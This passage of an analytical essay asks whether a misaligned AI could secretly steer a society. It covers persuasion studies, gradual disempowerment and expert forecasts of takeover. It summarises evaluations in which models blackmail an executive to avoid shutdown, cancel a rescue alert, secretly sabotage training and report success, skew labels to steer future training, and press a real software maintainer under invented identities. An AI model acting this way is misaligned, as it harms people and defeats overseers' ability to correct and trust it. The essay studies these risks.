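| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

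The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when it was slowed down. That is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that the AI found a new method of persuasion, comparable to the unfamiliar moves AIs have played in Go.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

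Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They also couldn't detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

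An AI could talk to people repeatedly. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total would level off at about 7 points just before each conversation and about 17 just after. But nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up like this, and people might get bored or start to argue back.

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, or ask them to guess. The results therefore don't show how people would respond if they recognised that they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. Participants in the experiments were poor at spotting inaccuracy. Whether they felt their partner had lied was barely related to the share of the partner's claims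 that were false.

Even so, participants could presumably work out which policy the AI was arguing for. An AI guiding a society covertly would have to hide its larger aim, perhaps by sounding neutral. This could make each conversation less persuasive, or it could help, because people wouldn't be on their guard.

### Advising the few who hold power

An AI might be able to steer a society without changing millions of minds. Bengio and colleagues point out that influencing the leaders of a strongly hierarchical government or company is enough, because leaders influence everybody below them. An AI could offer a dictator new technology or political advantages in return for what it wanted. It could also steal money for bribes or find material for blackmail.

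Those methods reveal to at least one person that the AI wants something. A dictator who makes a deal with it, for example, knows this, although he may be wrong about what it wants. Bengio and colleagues also describe a quieter method, in which the AI first earns someone's trust and then nudges them only when they are choosing between two actions.

Suppose a minister makes 200 close decisions a year, and the AI's advice raises the chance that each goes the AI's way from 50% to 60%. About 120 would then go its way instead of 100. Chance alone would produce 120 or more only about three times in a thousand, so an auditor who knew the AI's aim could probably catch it. But an auditor who didn't know the aim couldn't tell which decisions had gone the AI's way, and testing a thousand possible aims would produce about three false alarms even if the AI were honest.

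Advising only a few people also lowers the risk of exposure. If each person the AI tries to influence has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing and exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 0.1% for ten ministers and about 63% for 10,000 voters.

Some people already hand their judgement over to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users asked for word-for-word scripts for their romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, using phrases like "it wasn't me".

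Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind more highly than average. Developers who train an AI on these ratings may reward it for encouraging people to defer to it, though nobody intends that. Such conversations also became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine.

Advising a minister on energy policy is very different from giving relationship advice. She has other advisers, a finance ministry to convince and opponents who want her job. If she lost it, an AI that had spent years earning her trust would have to start again with her successor, unless the successor already used the same AI, which is plausible. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches, and if a few companies supply most of the AI, rival politicians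 may take advice from the same model.

### Shaping what many people read

Bengio and colleagues expect that an AI could also sway public opinion through social media, and so influence elections. Fake videos are a weak version of this because they can't respond to the viewer. An AI with enough influence could push politics towards more data centres, less regulation of AI and more robots.

Winning an election this way would take a lot of conversations. Suppose ten million people vote and the front-runner has 51%. To win, the AI has to get about 100,000 of the front-runner's supporters to switch to the other candidate. If one in fifty of those it talks to switches, it has to talk to nearly all 5.1 million of them. If one in ten does, it has to talk to a million. An AI could easily hold that many conversations if enough people were willing to talk to it.

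Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own results. Outside a paid study, few people choose to spend 14 minutes on a dense political argument with a machine. They add that how many people see a message tends to matter more than how persuasive it is. An AI that decides which stories appear first on everyone's phone might therefore have more influence than a more persuasive AI that few people talk to.

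A trusted forecaster can influence people without arguing for anything. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The energy ministry's forecasts could work similarly. The AI predicts that demand will soar, the government builds power stations, cheap electricity attracts data centres, and demand soars. Anyone who checked the AI's record would find the forecast correct, even though it had helped cause the rise in demand.

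### Running what nobody can do without

If an AI runs the grid, the tax system and the payment networks, it can guide people without persuading them. It decides which options a government minister sees and how long each would take. For example, it can design the system so that switching to a plan that uses less electricity would take five years, then truthfully report that delay when the minister asks for such a plan.

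Dependence would also leave people less able to resist, as Yampolskiy assumes in his argument for patience. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that dependence doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment, which is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A ministry that buys its forecasts from an AI could go back to making its own in a few months if it still employed ten people who knew how, but it might need years if it had cut those jobs to save money.

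### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through many decisions like that one, without any AI scheming to take it.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but these systems also need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers.
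2. As AI gets better and cheaper, organisations that keep people in these roles lose out to those that don't.
3. Once the systems no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less leverage to insist.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in the others.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

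Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour accounts for about 60%. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. If AI does the work, the wages stop and businesses have less reason to make what people want. People might still get richer for a time through investments or state payments, even as a growing share of the economy served other purposes. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy.

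Until now, ideas have needed living people to carry them, which has crudely limited how harmful a culture can become. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. If AIs write the songs, spread the arguments and keep people company, an idea could thrive however much it harmed its human believers. It could also change too quickly for people to learn to resist it the way they slowly learned to recognise spam.

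States have needed their citizens too. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate people, and one that depends on soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil-funded state that can ignore its citizens. Automating the police would also remove the possibility of officers changing sides.

The obvious remedy for one loss can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. This replaces lost wages, but people now rely for food on a state that no longer needs them. They can try to protect themselves by voting, but AI increasingly shapes voters' opinions. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a later reply to critics, Kulveit compares such remedies to a shell game, in which specialists in one system assume that another system will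 rescue it, although all the systems are coming to rely less on people.

### Objections and replies

One critic thinks the argument works only if the AIs are misaligned or a few people end up with all the power. If AIs do what their owners want, people could have AIs invest for them and keep their share of a growing economy. A defender replied that most people in the United States and Canada can't legally invest in some of the leading AI companies, and that people who live entirely on investments, unlike those who can still work, can't recover from losing their savings. The critic's side answered that AIs would face the same investment rules, so the rules would favour rich people over poor people, but not AIs over people.

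That last answer seems right about ownership, but people can own something without deciding what happens to it. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, a person could own shares in a thousand companies and leave every vote to an AI adviser.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also used kings as an example in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He said that monarchs with absolute power somehow became figureheads, and that English aristocrats, who owned the land and had all the political connections, mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A critic objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and subtly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. This is a good objection to the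 example of kings. The aristocrats are a better example because other people got rich without having to attack them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario more generally. He says it includes only feedback that makes things worse, and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people notice what is happening to them, form movements, resist pressure and sometimes start conflicts. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

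Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't simply stop the process because companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence laws and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But people also fought back against tobacco companies, with lawsuits, taxes and bans on smoking indoors. They did so when governments needed healthy workers and smokers' relatives could vote, and it is hard to say how much of that resistance would survive if neither workers nor votes mattered. Jedlička's criticism suggests that the process is less likely to go smoothly, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

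### Hidden rule with nobody hiding

Gradual disempowerment can look like covert guidance to the people living through it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections still take place and representatives approve what algorithms recommend, but the algorithms make the real decisions.

Suppose ministries buy the cheapest forecasts. AI companies can sell forecasts cheaply because they expect to profit from the power stations that optimistic forecasts lead to, so the optimistic forecasters win the contracts. After twenty years, the country has built dozens of power stations for data centres, though few voters remember asking for them. An investigator would find a steady push towards building power stations but no conspiracy, because each forecaster was only trying to win its next contract.

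*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three ways the philosopher Bales thinks AI could disempower people. AI could actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The forecasters could do the last two without actively exercising power over people. Covert guidance would involve all three, though people wouldn't see the exercise of power.

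Parliament could help distinguish forecasters seeking profit from an AI that wanted the electricity for itself by taxing data centres so heavily that they lost money. The forecasters should then lose interest in data centres, whereas the AI would keep pushing for them, although a clever AI might stop until the tax was repealed.

A hidden AI would also have an easy time steering a country that gradual disempowerment was already moving in the direction it wanted. It could add slightly to changes that everybody attributed to market forces, and people would have trouble working out how much it had contributed. However, evidence for gradual disempowerment isn't evidence of a hidden AI.

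### From an opinion to a country

The persuasion experiments measured the effect of one conversation in which no one argued the other side, as someone usually does in politics. The 2025 experiments suggest that even groups without much money could train persuasive models, so an AI that argued for power stations might face other AIs arguing against them. If both sides were equally persuasive, their effects might roughly cancel out.

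Campaigners on both sides of an issue could also use the same company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for. A misaligned model might influence the outcome less visibly, by arguing well for both sides but slightly better for one. If it moved people 13 points towards building power stations and 11 points against, campaigners on both sides would be pleased with it. Researchers could detect the difference by running the same kind of experiment, provided the model didn't recognise the test.

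Distrust is another limit, although there is little evidence for it so far. People might come to dismiss whatever they think an AI wrote, or talk only to people they know. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders whom people already trust. A superintelligence might overcome this by becoming someone's trusted companion, but its influence would then depend on millions of separate relationships, any of which could fail.

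Jedlička notes that history is full of unexpected turns, in which a trend reverses or a single catastrophe changes a society's course. Such turns make a long plan fragile if every step has to work. If twenty independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 12%.

But steering a society doesn't require a perfect forecast if deviations can be corrected as they arise. Suppose events push public support for data centres up or down by about 5 points in a typical year. Without intervention, support would typically end up about 25 points from where it started after 25 years. If an AI could undo half of any deviation from its target each year, support would typically stay within about 6 points of that target, even if the AI foresaw none of the events.

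The corrections would have to be large, though. Undoing half of a 6-point deviation means moving a whole country by 3 points, sometimes in a single year. A 14-minute conversation with today's AI moved willing participants by 1.9 points after several months. A superintelligence might do much better, but Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that influential theories of communication suggest hard limits on how far anyone can persuade people. The AI would also need to measure opinion accurately and respond before circumstances changed, and each correction would give people another chance to notice.

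How hard it is to steer a society depends on what the AI wants. Making sure that a particular person becomes prime minister in thirty years would require controlling countless chance events. Getting a country to produce more electricity is far easier, because there are many ways to do it, plenty of people already want it, and the AI can try again after losing a vote. The AI also wouldn't have to maintain public support permanently. The effect of a conversation may fade within months, but if parliament approves a power station during those months, the station may run for forty years.

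## How present systems act when their goals conflict with their operators'

An AI that can persuade people might not be inclined to steer them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes an AI's propensity to attempt something from its capability to do it. An AI might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which command would work, or know the command but use it only if asked. The persuasion trials measured capability, because the researchers told the models what to argue for. Evidence about propensity has to come from situations where an AI could act against its operators' wishes and nobody has told it to.

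### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. Researchers placed an AI in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down at five o'clock that afternoon.

Researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

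Some models wrote out their reasons before acting. According to VentureBeat, Grok 3 Beta called the blackmail "risky and unethical" but then recommended it anyway, citing the threat to its existence and the lack of time. In another run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair instead of making a threat. It posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required the disclosure. This is hidden influence on a very small scale, because she didn't know who was writing to her or why.

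In one variation, the AI learned that a better model with the same goals would replace it. Models still blackmailed the executive, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical or that they distrusted the replacement's intentions. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might not mind being replaced in this way, since its successor would carry on the work. All 16 models also leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's new direction, even if nobody planned to replace them.

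In a separate scenario, the executive faced a life-threatening emergency in a server room, and the AI could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it in at least some conditions, and one did so in 94% of runs. GPT-4.5 wrote that preventing the rescue would secure the goal its instructions had given it. Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived".

Directly ordering models not to endanger anyone or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate it.

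### How much the scenarios could show

Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. The experiments show that many models would do serious harm when little else would serve their goals. They don't show how often such a situation would arise, or what the models would have done with more options. For example, the models that let the executive die did not have the option of quietly influencing him over many years instead.

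Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have broader doubts about research on AI scheming. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Nim seemed to sign appropriately until Herb Terrace, the researcher studying him, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Ape-language research had relied on striking anecdotes and had few control conditions.

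In some experiments, researchers prompt the model much more openly. In one that Summerfield and colleagues describe, they told a model to pursue a goal, such as more efficient public transport, "at all costs" and added that nothing else mattered. The model then found out that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may simply have taken its instructions literally, so this behavior is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own. Taking instructions literally would still be dangerous, because real operators give careless instructions too.

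The reasons that models write down aren't fully reliable either. In another experiment, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned relying on it in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic suggest that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't prepare it to act on its own with tools. They think it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. This explanation fits the results of a related test about sabotaging research, in which Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

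Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with fiction about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A tendency that depends this much on training data isn't a fixed consequence of intelligence. Blackmail would still harm its victim, though, even if the AI had learned it from stories.

### Newer models and less dramatic offices

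Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered the 2025 scenarios contrived and wrote 35 of their own for *AM-Bench*. These cover seven fields, including finance, law and healthcare. In each one, an AI doing routine office tasks with no urgent deadline comes across a threat, such as a plan to retire it or cut off its data, and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to mislead its managers. Ten models went through every scenario 25 times, and another AI judged the results. Its verdicts agreed substantially with those of a human expert who checked 105 results.

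The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of responses in which five of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
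| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

None of the ten models misbehaved in more than 1.3% of responses when it faced neither a threat nor an opportunity, so they don't seem to seek out chances to misbehave during ordinary work. But self-protection can't explain all the results in the table, because GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more often when nothing threatened it than when something did.

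Some of the misconduct also seems too thoughtless to be part of a plan. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of responses, but in only 30% did it show that it recognised the threat, the opportunity and the wrongness of acting, and give a reason for its choice. So in at least 24.6% of responses, it misbehaved without doing all four. An AI secretly guiding a society would need to understand its own actions far better.

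### Recognising a test

A low score on a misconduct test can mean that a model is safe or that it has learned what the test looks like. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of scenarios resembling the tests. Examples in which the AI behaved well cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave good ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. But training on these scenarios didn't reduce misconduct on a broader set of checks, and they warn that it can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

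Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma gave better results. It worked as well on the tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the model's behaviour on the broader checks.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study on training models not to scheme. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites the study when warning that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation. For example, a model might act covertly in 10% of test runs before training and 1% afterwards because it learned to recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those. It would still act covertly 10% of the time when it thought nobody was testing it.

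There is some evidence that models behave worse when they judge a situation to be real or are told that nobody is watching. In a 2025 study, researchers had Claude assess whether its situation was real, and it blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. In later work, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. In a rerun of the 2025 scenarios, GPT-4.1 blackmailed more often when told that nobody would review its actions than when told of a compliance team, though the mention of a compliance team may itself have been a cue to behave well.

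### Secret and open disobedience

A model can defy its operators openly. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 recent models, 20 times each, as research assistants at a fictional AI laboratory. The team was about to use a training method despite the assistant's objection that it might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader had considered the objection and overruled it.

In total, the models interfered without permission in 100 of the 240 runs. They told the team about it in 88 of those runs and hid it in 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of the 12. In one run, Gemini reasoned that the team would just restart the job if the model cancelled it openly, so it secretly made the training ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

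In this scenario, open defiance was therefore much more common than secrecy. But Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would make particular models misbehave, so the figures can't be used to rank models or estimate a general rate. With only 20 runs, a model that would secretly sabotage the work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so.

Another of their experiments is more like the tilted forecasts in the energy ministry. The researchers asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the models that developers would use this label to train future AIs not to refuse in such cases.

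Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 3.3%, although the correct label was the same. When it could decline to label, it usually did, but it still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

The model was skewing a measurement to influence a later decision by other people, and the people using its labels wouldn't have known. Its purpose was narrow, and many people might sympathise with it. Models from other companies rarely did the same here, but the researchers had picked cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend. A clearer definition of "non-compliant" also removed most of the errors, so some may have come from a generous reading of the question.

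Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 influenced a junior employee. It had found evidence that its company was exaggerating a safety result, and management had told it to drop the matter. It couldn't contact outsiders, so it gave the hesitant employee the evidence, kept her informed of the stakes, and helped her word a public question to look like routine curiosity. It also warned her about the risks and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. She knew the AI's goal, but the outside researchers who read her question didn't know that an AI had helped write it.

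### False identities and a real software maintainer

Those people were all fictional, but in July 2026 an AI pressured a real person during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and affected, or tried to affect, real people and organisations, through 19 actions in total.

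Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, though most were part of one sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting another identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically instructed to deceive.

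AISI attributes this to the agent trying to complete its task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

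OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face also reported a security incident in July 2026 that arose while OpenAI was evaluating its models.

These events counter the objection that AIs deceive people only in fictional workplaces. The false identities also show that an AI can turn to social pressure even when its task has nothing to do with persuasion. But the agent was trying to get the maintainer to approve one piece of code so that it could finish one exercise. It did not appear to be trying to influence what he believed afterwards or how anyone ran the project.

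### From present systems to a superintelligence

The AISI incident lasted from 25 to 28 July. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. So an agent's work could remain useful after its run ended, but nothing in AISI's account suggests an aim beyond the challenge. An AI guiding a society would have to pursue one aim through years of elections, upgrades and unrelated work.

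Present tests also can't show whether an AI would keep hiding once people could no longer stop it, which is the difference between covert guidance and covert preparation. In all of these cases, people could still switch the AI off. Gemini had a practical reason to hide its sabotage, because the team could have undone it, so we can't infer much from its secrecy about what it would do if nobody could interfere.

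To find out whether an AI prefers guidance to harm, researchers would have to give it both options. They might place an AI in a simulated ministry, give it a goal, and let it pursue that goal by arguing openly, skewing its forecasts or threatening an official, each with a reasonable chance of success. They could then make it impossible for the ministry to remove the AI and see whether it stopped hiding its influence. The results would be evidence only about the AI they tested, and only if it believed the ministry was real.

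Greater capability could make behaviour better or worse. In AM-Bench, the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more than the full model, and GPT-5.5 misbehaved less than GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues think better safety training probably explains the improvement between generations. But at AISI, most of the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of its time. Developers change a model's training along with its abilities, so these comparisons don't show the effect of greater ability alone.

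A superintelligence would also have options that today's models lack. A model that resorts to blackmail when that appears to be its only way to stay in operation might act differently if it could earn the money to run itself, or persuade the executive with a good argument. A superintelligence might also find ways to harm people that no present model could carry out. We therefore can't predict its methods by imagining a more skilful version of today's agents, such as the one that invented several people to get its code approved.

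## What researchers and futurists expect

People who have studied superintelligence for years disagree about whether it will ever exist and, if it does, whether it would kill everyone, spare most people or look after them. Experiments on present systems can't settle this, so every forecast depends on assumptions about what kind of machine people will build and what goals it would have.

### The positions and their premises

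Yudkowsky and Soares are among those most certain that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They think current methods produce AIs whose goals nobody can choose or inspect, and that those goals will almost certainly leave people out. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (September 2026), Soares describes extinction as "the last human drawing the last breath" and calls it the most likely outcome.

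Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, raises a practical objection in the same article: someone has to assemble a deadly virus from its design, in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since researchers already ask AIs which experiments to run. If Xing is right, the AI would probably fail several times first, and each failure could expose it. That is a serious problem for an AI that must act quickly, but less so for one that has people's trust and years to work with them.

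Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection applies even more strongly to predictions of covert guidance, since a secretly guided society is supposed to look normal.

Yampolskiy also expects a disaster, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives his estimate of the probability as 99.99%. But he thinks an AI might first spend decades earning people's trust, so he and Soares could expect the same outcome but disagree about the years leading up to it.

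Greenblatt and Christiano take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously but expect many people to survive one, because sparing them would use so little of the AI's resources. Christiano has lately become more worried about how soon a takeover could happen. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In that quotation, he doesn't estimate how many people would die.

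The scenario closest to covert guidance comes from the biophysicist Gregory Stock. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, Stock imagines a "middling" AI deciding that people would make useful minions but might revolt if they knew they were serving it. It therefore convinces them that the work is their own idea and that the AI is serving them. It gets them to build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and put monitors everywhere, and Stock points out that people are already doing all of this.

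His premise is that people and AI have little to fight over, because people live in a thin, wet layer on the Earth's surface and an AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space. Companies build data centres because they expect to make money from them, which explains the construction without a hidden AI, so his scenario's resemblance to the present is weaker evidence than it looks.

Stock also describes how the arrangement could end. Over a century, people would unwittingly prepare for their own removal by training robots to do everything humans do, and they would come to rely on AI for transport, trade and power. An AI that had tired of them could then switch itself off, and those systems would stop. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, so he is exploring the idea of deceived servants more than forecasting it.

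Geoffrey Hinton hopes that people can make an AI that cares for them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AIs something like maternal instincts, because a baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. But mothers also mislead small children for their own good. An AI that cared for people in this way might secretly guide them unless its makers also taught it to be honest.

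Hinton doesn't claim that his hope will come true. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leading AI research at Meta, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He allows that other machines might one day surpass people, but he expects their designers to be able to build goals and limits into them. According to Axios, he considers any estimate of the chance of AI doom a wild guess, but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

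According to an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, intelligence isn't a single scale on which machines could overtake people, AI self-improvement would level off, and AIs won't develop goals of their own.

The first point is right about the word "intelligence", but an AI could be dangerous without topping a general scale if it were much better than people at strategy, persuasion and computer security. Levelling off would protect people only if it happened before AI became that capable. The third point is the most important, because an AI with no aims of its own has no reason to guide anyone. According to the essay, users can also read a chatbot's deliberations. But the experiments with planted hints showed that models often leave out what influenced their answers.

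In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Franzen (2026) expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. His premise is close to Brown's in the 1999 email exchange and contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

| Who | Expected or imagined outcome | Main premise | Would people know an AI was in control? |
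|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Present methods won't make an AI care about people | Perhaps not until the end |
| Yampolskiy | Disaster, perhaps after decades of calm | An AI that doesn't age can afford to wait | Not while it waits |
| Greenblatt and Christiano | Many people survive if AIs take over | Sparing people takes very little | Probably, in most versions |
| Stock | People serve an AI without realising it | People are cheap and useful | No |
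| Hinton | Very uncertain; people might live under an AI's care | Care could restrain a more intelligent being | He leaves this open |
| LeCun and *Persuasion* | No dangerous agent from present methods | Language models lack the necessary abilities or goals | There would be no such AI |
| Franzen | AI spares people, but people misuse it | Great intelligence brings respect for humanity | He leaves this open |

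Only Stock describes hidden influence that could last, and he presents it as a thought experiment. Yampolskiy describes concealment as a stage before an AI uses its power openly.

### Three doctrines

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, divide expert opinion into three camps.

- The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever first builds a superintelligence will be able to control it, and will gain enough military and economic power to overwhelm every rival.
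- The extinction doctrine predicts that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will do much of the work people do now, while countries and economies continue in a recognisable form.

Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but disagree about whether its makers can keep control. Supporters of the replacement doctrine doubt that AI will become so powerful, and disagree among themselves about whether its effects will be good.

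Amadori and colleagues also use the name "extinction doctrine" for predictions that civilisation will collapse or that people will live on in permanent subjugation. They keep the name because extinction is the most common prediction in this camp and they consider the other outcomes similarly grave. Covert guidance by a misaligned AI would therefore fall under the doctrine even if nobody died.

The doctrines also describe AIs that manipulate people by becoming indispensable to powerful figures, forming emotional attachments with users, or embedding themselves in power grids. These tactics help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The doctrines don't distinguish covert preparation from covert guidance.

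Stock's servants don't fit the scheme well. Their AI has escaped human control, as in the extinction doctrine, but people still work in the economy, as in the replacement doctrine. The scheme is better for sorting views about the power and control of AI than for predicting how people would live under AI. Its creators also have a stake in the debate. Two of them, including Andrea Miotti, work at ControlAI, and Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence prompted the essay in *Persuasion*.

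### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%.

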